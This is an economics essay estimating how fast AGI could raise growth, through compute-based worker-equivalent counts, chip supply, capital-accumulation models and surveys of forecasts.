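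| Land and materials | Yes | They are inputs and not tasks, though AI could help people find more or use less |
| Services people want from people | Yes, while the preference lasts | The human is part of what the customer is buying |

Jones and Tonetti give several examples of work that people will probably keep for decades, and the reasons differ. Rewiring a renovated building is hard to automate because it takes dexterity. Professional sport depends on fans preferring to watch people, since machines can already throw harder than any pitcher. Helping a patient with dementia through a confused night involves both dexterity and preference. A robot might one day be able to lift and calm the patient, but the family might still want a person there.

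The need to run experiments would slow science more than production. Slow trials, for example, would delay new medicines but not the automation of bookkeeping. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) describes research in which AI searches for promising discoveries faster but still depends on people's capacity to run experiments. In Restrepo's model, however, output can keep growing without any new science, because people can keep adding compute that uses existing methods.

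Land and materials could be a harder limit to overcome. Suppose they make up 5% of costs, nobody can find more of them or use them more efficiently, and the elasticity is one half. The ceiling is again 20, but this time moving workers can't raise it to 400, because retraining people doesn't supply more land or copper. The assumption is too strict, since builders can add storeys and engineers can find substitutes for scarce metals. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both land and energy. Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave these inputs out, which makes their explosive results less believable than their slow ones.

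Services that people want from other people are harder to judge. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, is always available and combines the skills of the best therapists in the world, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. He may be right about people who want relief from anxiety, but his argument is less convincing for those who want another human to know and care about them, because no amount of compute can make an AI human.

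This preference isn't a failure of AGI. If AI had to satisfy customers who specifically wanted a person, nothing could ever count as AGI. Whether it would hold back growth depends on whether the service is bottleneck or supplementary work. If people are content with the same number of concerts while everything else becomes plentiful, it would hold back nothing else. If they wanted ever more human care as they became richer, care would take a growing share of spending and the economy as a whole would grow more slowly. Even then, an AI-run steelworks could expand without asking any nurse to adopt AI. (Laws can also reserve work for people, whatever AI is able to do.)

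### From half a percentage point to 30% a year

Economists who emphasise bottlenecks usually expect modest growth. Tyler Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year, because he expects people and institutions to hold back even very intelligent AI. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel dispute some of his inputs and estimate 0.7.

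At the other end, Patel has argued that growth would reach 20% a year or more once AI can do what human workers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by 2040. The blogger found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI companies and policy, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median member of each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with the 1.7% typical of official and private long-run forecasts.

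The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI matches highly competent chief executives, and robots can run whole factories and do household tasks faster and more reliably than people. Economists gave it an average probability of 14%. Even then, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5% a year. The AI specialists' median was 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

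| Forecaster | Growth | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | About 0.5 points a year above normal | A great deal, but people and institutions hold it back |
| Economists, main forecast | 2.5% a year | Substantially more by 2030 than now |
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.5% a year in 2050 | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people |
| AI specialists, rapid progress | 5.3% a year in 2050 | The same |
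| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | A rising share of tasks, with machines everywhere improving as fast as computers have |
| Patel | 20% a year or more | What human workers can do |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | More than Jones assumes, and sooner |

The forecasts are mostly higher when they assume AI can do more of the work, so forecasters disagree partly about what AI will be able to do. AI in the rapid scenario still can't do every task, so the economists' 3.5% is not a forecast for AGI on the demanding definition.

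The economists' forecast is still surprisingly low. Twenty years of growth at 3.5% instead of 1.7% would make the economy about 42% larger. If the elasticity is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs, AI would produce that gain by making just 56% of tasks unlimited, and the rapid scenario seems to describe AI that can do far more than that. The tasks AI can't do therefore don't fully explain the forecast. The economists may also expect firms to adopt AI slowly, or expect a scarcity of robots and chips to keep its output far from unlimited.

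At Patel's figure of 20% a year, an economy becomes twenty times as large in a little over 16 years. Growth could last no longer than that at this rate if AI could do only 95% of tasks, the elasticity were one half and people stayed in their jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be about seven years. If AI could do every task, 20% growth could continue for as long as people or machines could build compute, robots and power plants fast enough.

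## How many workers could the available computing power replace?

On the day somebody finished the first AGI, it could run only on chips that already existed. If each copy needed a whole data centre, the economy would hardly notice AGI for years, however keen firms were to adopt it. If hundreds of copies could share one chip, there could be billions of them almost at once. The number of worker-equivalents is:

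N = (C × s) ÷ c

C is the running computing power, s is the share its owners make available for such work, and c is the computing power needed per worker-equivalent. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, similarly converts compute to "digital workers" and treats their number separately from the share of tasks that AI can do. AGI on the demanding definition raises that share to 100% but does not determine the number of workers.

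### From chips to workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI made the calculation for OpenAI. It reported that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, or 44% of its compute, to run its models. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed.) Epoch estimated that the models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

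The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would reduce the equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. It stresses that OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs, because its AI could not do everything those jobs involve.

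The same method works for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million of them were running, because chips take months to install. The total sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, and with a three-month installation delay, about 40 million would be running by the end of 2026.

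Most of those chips are already in use. The five leading AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they needed much of it for training and experiments. Some of the rest is used to choose the posts and adverts that people see on social media. A company with AGI could outbid many of these users, but not all of them at once.

The best evidence on token use comes from recent office work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first assumed that AI would need 140 million tokens for eight hours' work, then lowered this to about 10 million based on data from tasks such as building financial models, where the figure was roughly 7 to 30 million. Work requiring more judgement could take tens or hundreds of millions, according to the paper. At OpenAI's rate in 2025, one H100-equivalent produces about 40 million tokens a day.

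| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents running | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Share available for work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tokens for a day's work | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Workers per H100-equivalent | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| Worker-equivalents | About 3 million | About 64 million | About 960 million |

The middle case is more than a third of the American workforce of about 170 million people, but under 2% of the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion.

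Other estimates are mostly nearer the middle case than the extremes. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, a chip running all day and night would replace six people working eight-hour days, and the middle case would rise to 96 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives only 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. However, one of its methods starts from the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year. That method measures the AI work customers were paying for, which may be much less than the chips could do.

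The middle case could be too low, because most of the tokens in office tasks are text that the AI has already processed and can reuse with little computation. It could also be far too high, because all these figures come from tasks that today's AI can do, and the first AGI might be a much larger model that did much more reasoning per task. Replacing a bricklayer would also require a robot. For the first AGI, I put more weight on the range between the low and middle cases than on the high case.

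### What a year's investment would buy

These numbers can be checked against planned spending. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026. Nobody knows what the equipment for one worker-equivalent of AGI would cost, so the table uses three illustrative figures. The last column spreads that cost over five years and excludes electricity.

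| Equipment per worker-equivalent | Number that $725 billion buys | Share of US workforce | Share of world workforce | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 40 million | 24% | 1.1% | $3,600 |
| $180,000 | 4 million | 2.4% | 0.1% | $36,000 |
| $1.8 million | 0.4 million | 0.2% | 0.01% | $360,000 |

These numbers are generous, because the $725 billion also pays for things like Amazon's warehouses, and some of the chips will go to training.

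The yearly cost matters as much as the number of workers. At $360,000 a year, employers would use AGI only to replace very highly paid people, such as some surgeons and senior engineers. At $36,000, it would cost less than a typical American salary but more than most people in the world earn. Even at $3,600, many workers in poor countries would be cheaper.

Chip prices give some idea of which figure is realistic. Data from Epoch AI show that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, when the world's stock grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that servers and buildings add substantially to this. If they double it to $30,000, equipment would cost $7,500 per worker-equivalent in the middle case above and $75,000 in the low case. A cost of $1.8 million would mean that one worker needed 60 H100-equivalents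 running day and night, which is very high by today's standards but conceivable for the first version of a new system.

### Who would get the first AGI workers?

If there were enough compute for 64 million worker-equivalents and employers wanted several hundred million, they would bid up the price of compute until demand fell to match the supply. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% as demand for coding agents grew, and that Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to its rival Anthropic.

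With AGI, the price could rise much further. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The price of AI would have to rise at least fivefold before the engineer became cheaper.

Scarce AI goes first to the work that is worth most per hour of chip time, which isn't always the best-paid work. Suppose AI needs two chip-hours to replace an hour of a lawyer's work costing $100, but only a quarter of a chip-hour to replace an hour of a bookkeeper's costing $30. Each chip-hour then saves $50 in lawyers' wages or $120 in bookkeepers' wages. If the price of a chip-hour rises to $60, AI costs $120 for the lawyer's work and $15 for the bookkeeper's, so employers would replace only the bookkeeper.

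AI companies might value the chips even more highly for their own research. Seven million workers are few compared with the world's workforce, but Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people. If these companies used AGI mainly to improve AI, other employers would at first get little of it. Those employers might later get much more if the research made it possible to run AGI on fewer chips.

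This shortage makes firms' reluctance much less important. If half of all employers refused to use AGI and the other half wanted more than the chips could supply, the refusals would hardly reduce the amount of work AI did, because the willing employers would use the chips instead. Reluctance would lower the price of compute and change which jobs AI took first. It would start to limit the total amount of work AI did only once there was enough compute for all the willing employers.

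A shortage would also make Patel's revenue test more informative. Competition couldn't keep the price of AI far below wages while customers were bidding for every chip, so AGI would probably quickly raise AI companies' revenue.

### Comparative advantage, and a wage too low to matter

Economists have an old argument for why people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an hour of AGI can produce either $300 worth of chip design or ten legal letters, while a person can produce $3 worth of chip design or five letters. Each letter the AI writes then costs $30 in forgone chip design. If clients value the letters enough, it makes sense to pay a person up to $30 for each one, or $150 an hour. The person is worse at both jobs but gives up much less chip design per letter, which economists call a comparative advantage in writing letters.

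The argument assumes that the AI is too busy to write letters. If somebody can start another copy, the first can go on designing chips while the second writes ten letters for the cost of an hour of compute. If that hour costs 30 cents, each letter costs three cents, and the person can earn at most 15 cents an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, but nobody could live on that wage. Restrepo derives the same limit on wages from the cost of compute.

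Critics of the argument suggest that the going rate for human work could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. With the US federal minimum at $7.25 an hour, a full-time job would then pay about $1.50 a year. Employers wouldn't offer such a job, because checking the person's work would cost more than that. People might also slow down the much faster AI systems they worked with.

Both sides can be right about different periods. While compute is scarce, comparative advantage could keep most people employed at reasonable wages, though not necessarily in their current jobs. It offers little protection once another copy of the AI costs almost nothing to run. How much time people would have to prepare depends largely on how quickly the supply of compute grows.

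### Chip plants, memory, power and money

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply chain that a few companies control. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Three firms make most of their high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build the machines that TSMC and the memory firms need to print tiny circuits. Chip production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies expands.

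Available computing power has continued to grow very quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

Electricity supply would not stop AI from doing the work of the first tens of millions of people. AI data centres could draw about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which cites Stanford's AI Index and compares the figure to New York State's peak demand. The central assumptions in *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* imply that AI would use about 20 kilowatt-hours to do one person's work for a day. At that rate, doing the work of 64 million people for 240 days would use about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year,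 while doing the work of half the world's workforce would use more than a quarter and require many new power stations.

Finance may become a limit sooner. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five large technology firms invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, so they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's compute, investment would have to more than double each year to keep quadrupling their supply. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic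 growth dramatically.

AGI might raise interest rates. If equipment costing $180,000 did work worth $60,000 a year, it would pay for itself in three years, and many investors would need money to buy it at the same time. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, expect the real cost of capital to rise rapidly if such AI needs a lot of equipment. Higher interest rates would rule out the less profitable uses first.

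The supply of computing power can probably still grow a lot. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, told Patel in 2025 that developers could increase training compute by another three or four orders of magnitude before it took up a sizeable share of world output. If the total stock of compute grew a thousandfold, even the low case would rise from 3 million worker-equivalents to about 3 billion.

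### More work from each chip

The number of worker-equivalents can also grow without more money or more chips. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Running agents depends heavily on memory, so peak speed understates how much better new chips are at it. By Epoch's newer index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

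That pace may not last. A Russian report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, but Epoch expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the next step. The index also measures chips' theoretical performance. When Epoch tested the index with one model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

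Better software has probably helped even more. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, which found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. Benchmarks also test a narrower range of abilities than jobs require, and customers often spend the savings on a stronger model. But AGI would be most expensive when new, and if its cost then fell at anything like this rate, the initial shortage of chips would soon matter much less.

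The table shows how long it would take for the number of worker-equivalents to match each workforce. That number could double each year from more chips alone. It would grow sixfold each year if the stock of chips doubled annually and AGI needed only a third as much compute per worker as the year before.

| Starting point | Growth per year | Years to match the US workforce | Years to match the world workforce |
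|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 3 million | Twofold | 5.7 | 10 |
| Low, 3 million | Sixfold | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Middle, 64 million | Twofold | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Middle, 64 million | Sixfold | 0.5 | 2.2 |

These times cover only the computing, and automating warehouse or building work would also have to wait for robots. For work that needs only compute, the growth rate matters more than the uncertain estimate of how many tokens a day's work takes. If that estimate were ten times too low, the dates would be 3.3 years later if computing power doubled each year, but only 1.3 years later if it grew sixfold each year.

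## How fast could factories, robots and power plants be built?

Chips would be enough for an AI-run accountancy firm, but AGI that lays bricks or makes steel would also need robots, buildings and power plants. People would have to build the first ones using existing factories. Robots could then build more factories, which could make more robots. The speed of this cycle depends on how much the equipment costs, how much of their income people invest, and how long everything takes to build.

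### Growth without new workers

In today's economy, the limited number of workers restricts how much extra equipment can add. The economist Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Patel, argues that once robots and computers remove this limit, building more equipment can sustain growth by itself. Output then rises in proportion to equipment, and the economy can grow at a steady rate:

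growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that people invest instead of consuming, and depreciation is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If each dollar of equipment yields 40 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of that, and 5% of the equipment wears out, the economy grows by 5% a year.

The yield depends on the price of AI labour. A worked example can use the same kind of formula as the first section:

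Y = A × M^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

M is ordinary machines and buildings, measured in years of today's GDP. N is labour, measured in multiples of today's workforce. Suppose that today M is 3 and N and output Y are both 1, which makes A about 0.69. If people did all the work and their number never changed, saving 25% of output each year, with 5% of machines and buildings wearing out annually, would raise output by about 29%. Growth would then stop, because all the saving would go to replacing what wears out.

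Now suppose AI does all the work, and let c be the cost, in years of GDP, of equipment that replaces the whole workforce. American GDP is roughly $180,000 per worker, so c = 1 means $180,000 for each worker-equivalent. Total capital is K = M + cN. Output is highest when a third of the capital is ordinary machines and two thirds is AI labour, which gives:

Y/K = 0.367 × c^(−2/3)

At c = 1, or $180,000 of capital per worker-equivalent, each dollar of capital yields about 37 cents a year. People invest a quarter of that, about 9 cents, while 5 cents' worth of equipment wears out, so growth is about 4%. At c = 0.1, or $18,000, the yield is $1.70 and growth is about 38%. At c = 10, or $1.8 million, the yield is 8 cents. A quarter of that is 2 cents, which doesn't cover depreciation, so AI labour could not sustain growth by itself. The break-even point is c = 2.5, or about $450,000.

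Trammell points out that better technology (A) would also raise the growth rate of such an economy permanently. At c = 0.1, a 10% improvement in A would raise it from 38% to 42%. Today, the same improvement would raise output only once, by about 15% after investment had caught up.

### Sixty workers to a machine

The 38% figure relies on a doubtful assumption about how much labour each machine can use. At c = 0.1, the best split of capital gives each machine sixty times as much labour as it has today. Some of the extra labour would be useful, since robots could run factories all night and repair machines before they broke. But a fortieth robot would probably add little to an excavator's output.

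The formula allows this because its elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, but the evidence suggests the true value is lower. Trammell cites a review of 77 studies, which found that capital and labour in the American economy do not easily replace each other. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 from the same line of research. The table repeats the calculation for lower elasticities, again with 25% saving and 5% depreciation.

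| Cost of replacing the workforce | Per American worker | Growth at elasticity 1 | Growth at elasticity 0.5 | Growth if proportions are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years of GDP | $18,000 | 38% | 11% | 3% |
| 1 year | $180,000 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 years | $1.8 million | Not self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |

Cheap AI labour raises growth much less when machines are needed alongside it. At an elasticity of substitution of one half, cutting the cost of AI labour by 90% raises growth from 3% to 11%, rather than from 4% to 38%. Saving also matters more in this case. If people invested half of output, growth after the same cost cut would be 27% at an elasticity of one half and 11% with fixed proportions.

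The lower figures may be too pessimistic, because M includes houses, shops and offices as well as factories. As Trammell notes, a cheap house plays no part in making computers or robots. If an economy built mostly factories, and so needed machines and buildings worth only one year of output, it would grow by about 40% a year. This assumes fixed proportions, c = 0.1 and half of output reinvested.

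The example also leaves out several other things. Chips wear out faster than buildings. If AI equipment lost 20% of its value each year and people kept the same split of capital, growth at an elasticity of one would fall from 38% to 28% at c = 0.1, and at c = 1 the economy would shrink. Land matters less in this formula. If it earned 5% of all income, growth at c = 0.1 would fall by only about a third by the time the stock of equipment had grown a thousandfold. (At a lower elasticity, land could stop growth altogether.)

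Leaving out human labour makes little difference once AI does most of the work, but at the start people are the entire workforce. If c is 0.1, a tenth of GDP buys enough equipment to match the whole human workforce. In the formula, people could spend that much in the first year, after replacing worn-out machines, and output would rise by 59%. In reality, much of GDP consists of services such as haircuts, housing and hospital care, which can't be converted into robots. The factories that make chips and motors are only a small part of the economy, and they would have to expand first.

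### How cheap is a digital worker?

Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same model to ask when world output would grow by more than 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. Both ordinary capital and AI labour come from investment, and labour has an exponent of 0.7. If s is the saving rate, growth exceeds 30% when an AI worker costs at most:

s^(10/7) × $150,000

With 25% saving, the limit is about $21,000. The worked example gives about $24,000 after depreciation, so the two agree fairly well.

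To estimate the actual cost, they assume that AGI would need as much computation as a human brain. Their preferred estimate of 10^15 operations a second gives about $15,000 per worker, just under the limit if people save 20% of output. That figure spreads the price of a chip and its electricity over all the work it does in three years, so it is the cost of a year of work rather than the price of the equipment. On their other assumptions, the chip capacity alone would cost about $19,000, so using the equipment price instead changes little.

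Changes in the estimate of the brain's computation and in hardware prices matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that with a high estimate, which is ten times larger, explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices. They expected hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost of even that much computation under the limit in roughly seven years.

They also leave robots out of the cost of an AI worker, though they mention that industrial welding robots cost around $100,000 each. Adding one to every AI worker would raise the cost per worker to $115,000, and growth in the worked example would be about 7%. That estimate is too pessimistic, since office work needs no robot and one robot can cover several shifts. Even so, the price of robots could matter more than the price of computing.

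Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn that the calculation uses economic models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### What a planner would spend

The *GATE* model adds several features to the simple formula. Its tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so too little of one task limits the gains from doing more of the others. AI learns to do the tasks gradually as developers use more computing power. A single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

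Potlogea and Ho (2025) described the results of Epoch AI's model in a newsletter, *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth passed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it could do somewhere between half and 70%. They then assumed that research was less rewarding for whoever paid for it, that investors saw an even chance of automation stopping at 30% of tasks, and that workers who lost their jobs never found others. Under these less favourable assumptions, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

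On its default settings, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The model's planner also spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, which is nearly a quarter of world output and more than thirty times what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026.

Part of the explanation is that the planner knows what the investment will earn, owns the results, and puts AI to work as soon as that is worthwhile. Real investors face competitors who may take most of the profit, and Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes. Adding the less rewarding research and the doubtful investors to the model cut AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which explains only some of the difference. Potlogea and Ho say they are not sure what explains the rest.

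The planner in *GATE* may well buy so many chips because the model leaves out robots. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, so the planner can automate even bricklaying by buying chips. The model is therefore a poor guide to how fast people could automate construction and manufacturing. It also holds all technology except AI constant, which pushes its estimates the other way, toward slower progress.

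### Counting what each industry needs

Another method uses input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machining and other inputs each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applied the method to 402 American industries, using tables for 2017. It replaced workers with robots and chips and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumers, output would double every 20 months.

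Binder finds that a tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips would hardly slow this growth, but in the worked example the same increase cuts growth from 38% to 4%. The results differ because Binder's tables hold labour per machine at about today's level, so robots and chips are a small part of the total cost. If they made up 2% of it, a tenfold price increase would raise the total by only 18%. In the worked example, two thirds of capital always goes to AI labour, so its price has a large effect on growth.

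Binder's economy can still grow fast because it produces machinery, materials, energy and factories, and hardly anything that people consume. He measures its output in physical quantities rather than GDP because the price of manufactured goods would collapse. An economy could double its output of steel and robots every year while GDP, which also includes childcare and live music, grew much more slowly.

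He also simulated the years just after AGI arrives, using a simpler table of 71 sectors. Investors would bid against each other for machine tools and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive at first. More people might work in factories. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Total economic output would take several years to double.

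This delayed start is more believable than the 59% jump in the worked example, because the robots have to be built first. It also means the yearly doubling applies to a later stage. In the first few years after AGI, a business owner would mostly notice shortages of electricians and industrial motors.

RAND, an American research organisation, reached much lower estimates by simulating standard growth models under a wide range of assumptions. It compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can fully replace them. Annual GDP growth was on average only 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, even though RAND assumed that people could deploy such AI safely and successfully. RAND called this result an upper bound. If the first world grew at about 2% a year, the second would grow at about 6%.

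### Growth that speeds itself up

Everything so far assumes that technology stays the same, apart from AI in the *GATE* model. If AI also does research, growth could accelerate. More equipment would produce more output, some of which would pay for research, and the resulting ideas would make all the equipment more productive.

Whether this leads to ever faster growth depends on the return to research and on how much output rises when people double everything they can build. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the return to research, which accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If the doubling multiplies output by 2^d, growth accelerates when d + 0.32 is greater than 1, so d must exceed 0.68. If land were the only thing people couldn't build and it had an exponent of 0.05, d would be 0.95, well above 0.68. The condition would fail only if land and other fixed resources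 had a combined exponent of about 0.32 or more.

Data could play a similar role. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which doing a task produces data that makes AI better at it. For example, when a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, it generates examples that help AI learn to draft better ones. Data from one task can also improve AI at other tasks, so automation may spread from a few industries to the rest.

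If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls slowly, as a power of time. It might take ten years to fall to a tenth and a hundred years to fall to a hundredth. People keep some tasks that AI could do because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. But if people can also build more capital, output becomes infinite within a finite time, while wages stagnate.

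No real economy can have infinite output, so the result only shows that data and capital reinforce each other strongly until something outside the model stops them. The result also depends on data never losing its value, which is reasonable for a record of how to tie a knot but less so for ten years of customer calls about discontinued products.

In this model, unlike the others, human adoption matters because it supplies data that robots learn from. Robots learn to repair boilers partly from data on boiler repairs, for example, and somebody has to let robots or cameras into the boiler room to collect it. An AGI that learned as quickly as a good apprentice would need very little of this data. But if AI could reach that level only by accumulating data, reluctant users could delay AGI itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

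### Waiting for the concrete to set

A power plant produces nothing until it is finished. This delay matters more the faster the economy grows, because the plants that open today were funded from the smaller output of a few years ago. If all equipment in the worked example took a year to start working, growth at c = 0.1 and an elasticity of one would fall from 38% to about 27%. A three-year delay would cut it to 19%. At c = 1, the same delay would reduce growth only from 4% to 3%.

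Erdil and Besiroglu also examined delays of a few years and concluded that they would reduce growth only slightly. That seems too optimistic, at least for growth as fast as they have in mind. They are right that a delay alone doesn't stop an economy from growing, and AGI might shorten it by designing faster and building around the clock. But robots would still have to wait for concrete to harden and for inspectors to arrive.

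Rapid expansion also costs more. When everybody wants cranes at once, builders pay more for them, make do with worse ones and leave half-finished sites waiting for parts. Economists call these extra expenses adjustment costs. In the *GATE* model, adding I of ordinary capital to an existing stock K costs:

I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

The constant a is measured in years, and its default value is 1. If the world spent an amount equal to its entire capital stock in one year, the stock would grow by 73%, and adjustment costs would absorb the other 27% of the money. (The paper's list of settings says that about 70% would be lost, which doesn't match its own formula and may be a slip for the share that remains.)

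In the worked example, this cost would reduce growth at c = 0.1 from 38% to 31%. Studies of British data for 1970 to 2000 estimate that a is between about 1 and 3, and at a = 3 growth would be 25%. Other estimates go as high as 10, which would reduce growth to 16%. All these estimates come from economies whose capital stock grew by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well the formula describes an economy growing ten times as fast.

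Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle early on. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so if it became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 9%. He expects only oil to run short, once the economy has grown severalfold. If people also chose not to burn coal and gas, they would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and output would double about every two years instead of every year.

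However, a material can be essential even when it makes up a small share of costs. A motor won't run without its copper, for example. If mines took longer to open than factories, copper would slow growth even if it remained a small expense. Binder's figures support the claim that the earth contains enough material more strongly than the claim that miners could extract it in time.

Land and energy would limit growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. They conclude that the economy could grow about a hundredfold without becoming more efficient. At 30% growth a year, it would reach that limit in under 18 years.

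### Would people save enough?

Investment requires somebody to consume less than they could. The world now saves about 27% of its output, according to the *GATE* paper, but much of that replaces what wears out. Binder says Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. A fast build-out would therefore require people to consume less, or to build robot factories instead of maintaining old shops and offices.

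AGI gives people reasons to save both more and less. Each dollar they invest would earn far more than it does now. But somebody who expects to be several times richer in five years has little reason to go without a holiday today. The *GATE* model balances these two considerations in a standard way, which implies this rule for steady growth:

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ η

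In the model, people are impatient and discount future well-being by 5% a year by default. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 6, the highest value allowed, people would risk at most 13% of their consumption for an even chance of doubling it. At the default of 1.45, they would risk up to 41%.

In the worked example, with c = 0.1 and an elasticity of one, the default values imply that people would save 68% of their income. If η were 6, they would save only 19%. The planner's enormous investments therefore depend partly on a guess about how people would feel about getting rich very quickly.

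Growth also depends on who receives the income. If AI did most of the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of equipment, and Trammell notes that rich people have tended to save more than poor people. Suppose half the equipment belongs to people who save 50% of their income and half to people who save 10%. At c = 1, the first group would own four fifths of the equipment after ten years, and the average saving rate would have risen from 30% to 42%. Growth would speed up even if nobody saved a larger share of their income, but ownership would become very unequal.

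### When money would be the limit

High profits would attract finance quickly. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks, or in 25 weeks if it worked only 40 hours a week. This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI. A factory owner could buy ten such robots and use the savings to buy ten more within months, with little need to borrow from a bank.

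If many owners tried this, robot makers would run out of stock and raise their prices. The delay would then come from a shortage of robots, not money, and robot makers would have the profits and the motive to build more factories. Investors could also outbid other borrowers. In the worked example at c = 1, capital earns about 32% a year after depreciation, so a family looking for a 7% mortgage would have trouble finding a lender.

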